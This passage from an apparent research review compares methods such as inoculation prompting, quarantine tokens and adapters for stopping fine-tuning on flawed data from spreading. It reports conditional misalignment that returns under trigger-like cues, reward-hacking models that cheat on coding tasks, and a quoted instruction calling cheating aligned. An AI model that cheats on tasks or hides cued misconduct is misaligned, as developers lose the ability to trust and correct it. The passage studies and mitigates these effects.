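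*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes an instruction of this type. The instruction tells the model that the training run is partly a search for weaknesses in the tasks, asks it to cheat whenever it can, and describes cheating as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

The 75–90% figure refers to the misalignment that cheating causes. Inoculation seems to do less against cheating itself. In coding experiments for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model without any countermeasure cheated on 49.8% of tasks under one system prompt. Inoculated models cheated at average rates of 23% to 45% under four different system prompts, with wide margins of error. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that an instruction to cheat can also lead a model to try more cheating strategies during reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training answers.

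### Does the behavior stay in its context?

Spillover occurs when a model shows a tagged behavior even though the tag is absent. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions can miss it, because the behavior may return only when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment when the behavior is broad misconduct.

The researchers first found this topic-dependent misalignment in models trained on recipes. The fish recipes all included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. When fish recipes made up 20% of the training set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip and 0% when they said they were bored on a road trip.

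The researchers also trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, on insecure code followed by harmless conversations, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. For the first two, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. For the teaching data, the cue was a message from a user preparing class materials.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
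|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |

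These rates differ too much to treat as one finding. Training on harmless conversations afterwards removed nearly all of the problem, and the teaching context worked almost perfectly for GPT-4o. Mixing worked much less well. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o's rate still stayed under 0.4% without the cue, but it was 25.0% with the cue. The small share of harmless chat apparently taught the model to tell the regimes in the mixture formula apart by the form of the prompt, and its conduct under the insecure-code regime hardly improved.

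### Prompts with the opposite meaning

Inoculated models had the same weakness, and the cues were harder to predict. Tan and colleagues had already found that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code could become misaligned when told "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that similar models gave misaligned answers under system prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not produce misaligned answers from the original model or from one trained on secure code.

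In their most extreme case, the researchers mixed 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in a distinctive format. When later asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

They then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. One showed no benefit, and they excluded it from further tests. With the instruction restored, the rate was nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but brought the persona back 90% of the time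 in others. With a different inoculation, about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might, the persona returned only when a prompt closely resembled the instruction.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what such prompts have in common. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on five sets of bad advice, including legal advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

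The researchers then tried many other system prompts, comparing the model's internal activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples. The closer the match, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for the two models. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted misalignment less well (0.67 and 0.51). In a separate test with capitalized answers, text similarity had no predictive value, while activations gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. Developers could use such measurements to choose which prompts to test, although the correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the behavior.

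### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

Anthropic's results may look better because its models train on answers they wrote themselves (on-policy training) and because those answers include the model's reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, given under an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and help honestly with everything else.

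GPT-4.1 was trained either on its own wrong answers (on-policy) or on those of Qwen3-32B. With the training instruction restored, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after on-policy training, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's answers. Prompts similar or opposite in meaning to the instruction no longer caused any misalignment in the on-policy version. In a repeat with other models, on-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

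To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's wrong answers. DeepSeek's misalignment rate under the training instruction was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning. It was 6.3% when Qwen had reasoned first but the researchers deleted the reasoning, and 3.1% when they kept it. The reasoning probably works as a longer inoculation, because it restates in every example that the user wants a wrong answer.

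Records of what people did are never the model's own answers, so a developer who trains on them starts from the less favorable case. The developer can still add reasoning to the records. For example, a model could write out why a lawyer in 2023 told a tenant to sign a letter, much as a rewriter can put an explanation before an old record.

### A new token with a meaning taught in advance

Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt can also appear in a user's prompt, so O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an invented token that stands for a "quarantine" mode (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*). A new token means nothing to a model at first, so they taught its meaning in midtraining before using it.

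The base model, from NVIDIA, has 120 billion parameters. It trained on 300 million tokens of generated documents and an equal amount of its earlier pretraining text. In the documents, AI systems in quarantine mode give risky advice, deceive people or help malicious users, and a commentary explains that they do so only because of the mode. After some general training in conversation, the model trained on 18,447 examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode.

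The researchers then gave the model new requests for advice and six broader tests of misalignment, all without the token. They compared it with a model that had not trained on the documents. They also tried three system prompts that mentioned a special mode in ordinary words.

| Midtraining | Test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Quarantine documents | Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.17 |
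| Quarantine documents | "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Quarantine documents | "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine documents | "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The midtraining more than halved both rates under the ordinary prompt, but including the English word "quarantine" in the prompt undid nearly all of the benefit. Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts had produced almost no misalignment, so their wording alone did not cause it. Using a token that users can't type doesn't prevent spillover if the model associates that token with ordinary words.

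Plain inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better than the new method and did about as well on the broader tests. To test whether harmless features of the training answers were preserved, the researchers had put some answers into German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English. Plain inoculation prompting preserved these features at least as well as the new method. With settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model, the new method did not work reliably at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice.

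More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, both rates were lowest with 300 million tokens and higher with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the behavior in such documents more readily than the statement restricting it. If they are right, a developer who writes many explanations of why an old rule no longer applies could reinforce that rule.

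The meaning of the documents explained only part of the effect. In some versions, quarantine mode made an AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These documents still lowered the two rates by about 9 and 13 points on average, which supports the explanation that models tie behavior to any distinctive training prompt.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward models for risky advice. Midtraining on a mixture of all three kinds of misbehavior worked in every run, while plain inoculation failed in at least one. When the reward also covered formatting instructions, plain inoculation did better. The midtrained models' misalignment partly returned whenever a test question came with formatting instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that a related approach, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, did not protect a model from misalignment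 caused by reward hacking.

### Leaving some examples without the instruction

If every training example includes the inoculation instruction, the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore picked out the 5% of their examples that were free of the unwanted behavior. They paired these clean examples with a variety of ordinary prompts, including one with the opposite instruction. They repeated the clean examples to fill 25% of the training run, and added the inoculation instruction to all the others.

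They tested this on six combinations of a model, a wanted habit and an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary (wanted) and harmful financial advice (unwanted). Spillover was lower than with ordinary inoculation in all six, and the models kept more of the wanted habit on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gains, because ordinary inoculation did worse even when the same examples were repeated equally often. The models still showed the unwanted behavior when a prompt asked for it, though replacing some of the bad answers given under the instruction with clean ones reduced this behavior.

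Bad examples missorted as clean increased spillover substantially, while clean examples that received the instruction by mistake had little effect. For a developer sorting records by date, this suggests keeping a small clean set of only those records that certainly follow current law.

### Adapters in place of instructions

An instruction can't keep a model from learning a behavior as its default if the instruction doesn't produce that behavior before training. Riché and colleagues avoid this limit with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights attached to a model. They first train one adapter on the unwanted behavior alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Afterward they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The first adapter serves the same purpose as the instruction, because it makes the unwanted behavior likely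 while the second adapter trains.

In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded in a cipher that the model could not use on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With adapters, the model learned to write some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training. Adapters also worked for hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write even when instructed to.

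The basic version of the method produced fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also retained less of the wanted behavior. The versions that retained more had more triggers. Across nine setups, adapters offered the best trade-offs on average, but the margins of error are too wide to say by how much.

A developer could in principle train the first adapter on judgments under an old statute. This might suit models that recall the statute too poorly for a sentence in the prompt to elicit it.

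### Labels for the strength of evaluation

Sometimes every available record has the same kind of flaw, so there are no clean examples to set aside. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) labeled each example with a description of the evaluator it was meant to satisfy. When they used the trained model, they described a better evaluator than any in the training data.

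In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers about politics written from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with a label on each answer naming its point of view. They then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. A grader judged 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, which may have made some of the results look better.

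The other experiment used reinforcement learning on simple sums. The model earned a reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be persuaded. The researchers trained only on persuadable evaluators and then set the label to zero. The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. This average combines six runs in which the model learned to use the label well and three in which it did not.

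This is one of the few methods that address rules absent from the training data, but it works only if the rules vary along a scale the model can extend. For example, a developer might label sales calls with the commission rate, then prompt the model with a rate of zero. Statutes don't vary along such a scale. A model couldn't infer from German tenancy law up to 2024 that an email would become sufficient in 2025.

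### From harmful examples to outdated ones

None of these experiments used records that were right under older rules. The legal examples in Kwon and colleagues' study contain bad advice, not advice that a later amendment made wrong. Nearly all the evidence of broad misconduct after narrow training comes from training on deliberately harmful answers, and the main exception is training on unpopular tastes. A few hundred letters that tell tenants to sign their objections probably give a model little reason to infer malice. Transcripts of doctors hiding a cancer diagnosis are a greater risk, because they look like deception by present standards.

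The evidence for selective learning itself is broader. It worked for languages, capital letters and misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and the abusive replies on Change My View were real platform data. The restaurant review case is the most similar to training on outdated rules, because the model had to learn to rate reviews without keeping a pattern that held only in its training data.

For legal records, the instruction should probably quote the old rule instead of giving only a date. In the Chinese and German tests, a date often failed to make a model apply the right version of the law, and the statute text worked much better. Under the formula of Wichers and colleagues, if a date brings out the old law only half the time, the model can still absorb much of that law as a general habit. Omitting the instruction at deployment only discourages the old answer, so the model still needs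 to get the new rule from other examples or from the prompt.

A behavior that returns when someone restores the instruction is dangerous if the training data was harmful, but it is what the developer wants if the data applies old law and the dispute dates from 2019. The problem with old law is that a prompt may restore the old rule by accident. The experiments with opposite meanings suggest that even a system prompt such as "Do not apply the law as it stood before 2025" could do this. Stating the current rule may be safer, though neither wording has been tested on legal data. A developer can check for spillover by writing questions about 2025 disputes that use the headings and phrases of the old letters.

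Platform norms are harder to handle because the developer has to know the unwanted behavior well enough to describe it. An instruction based only on the written rules of Reddit's relationship forum would not mention that members tend to recommend breakups, so the model would learn that tendency as part of giving ordinary advice.
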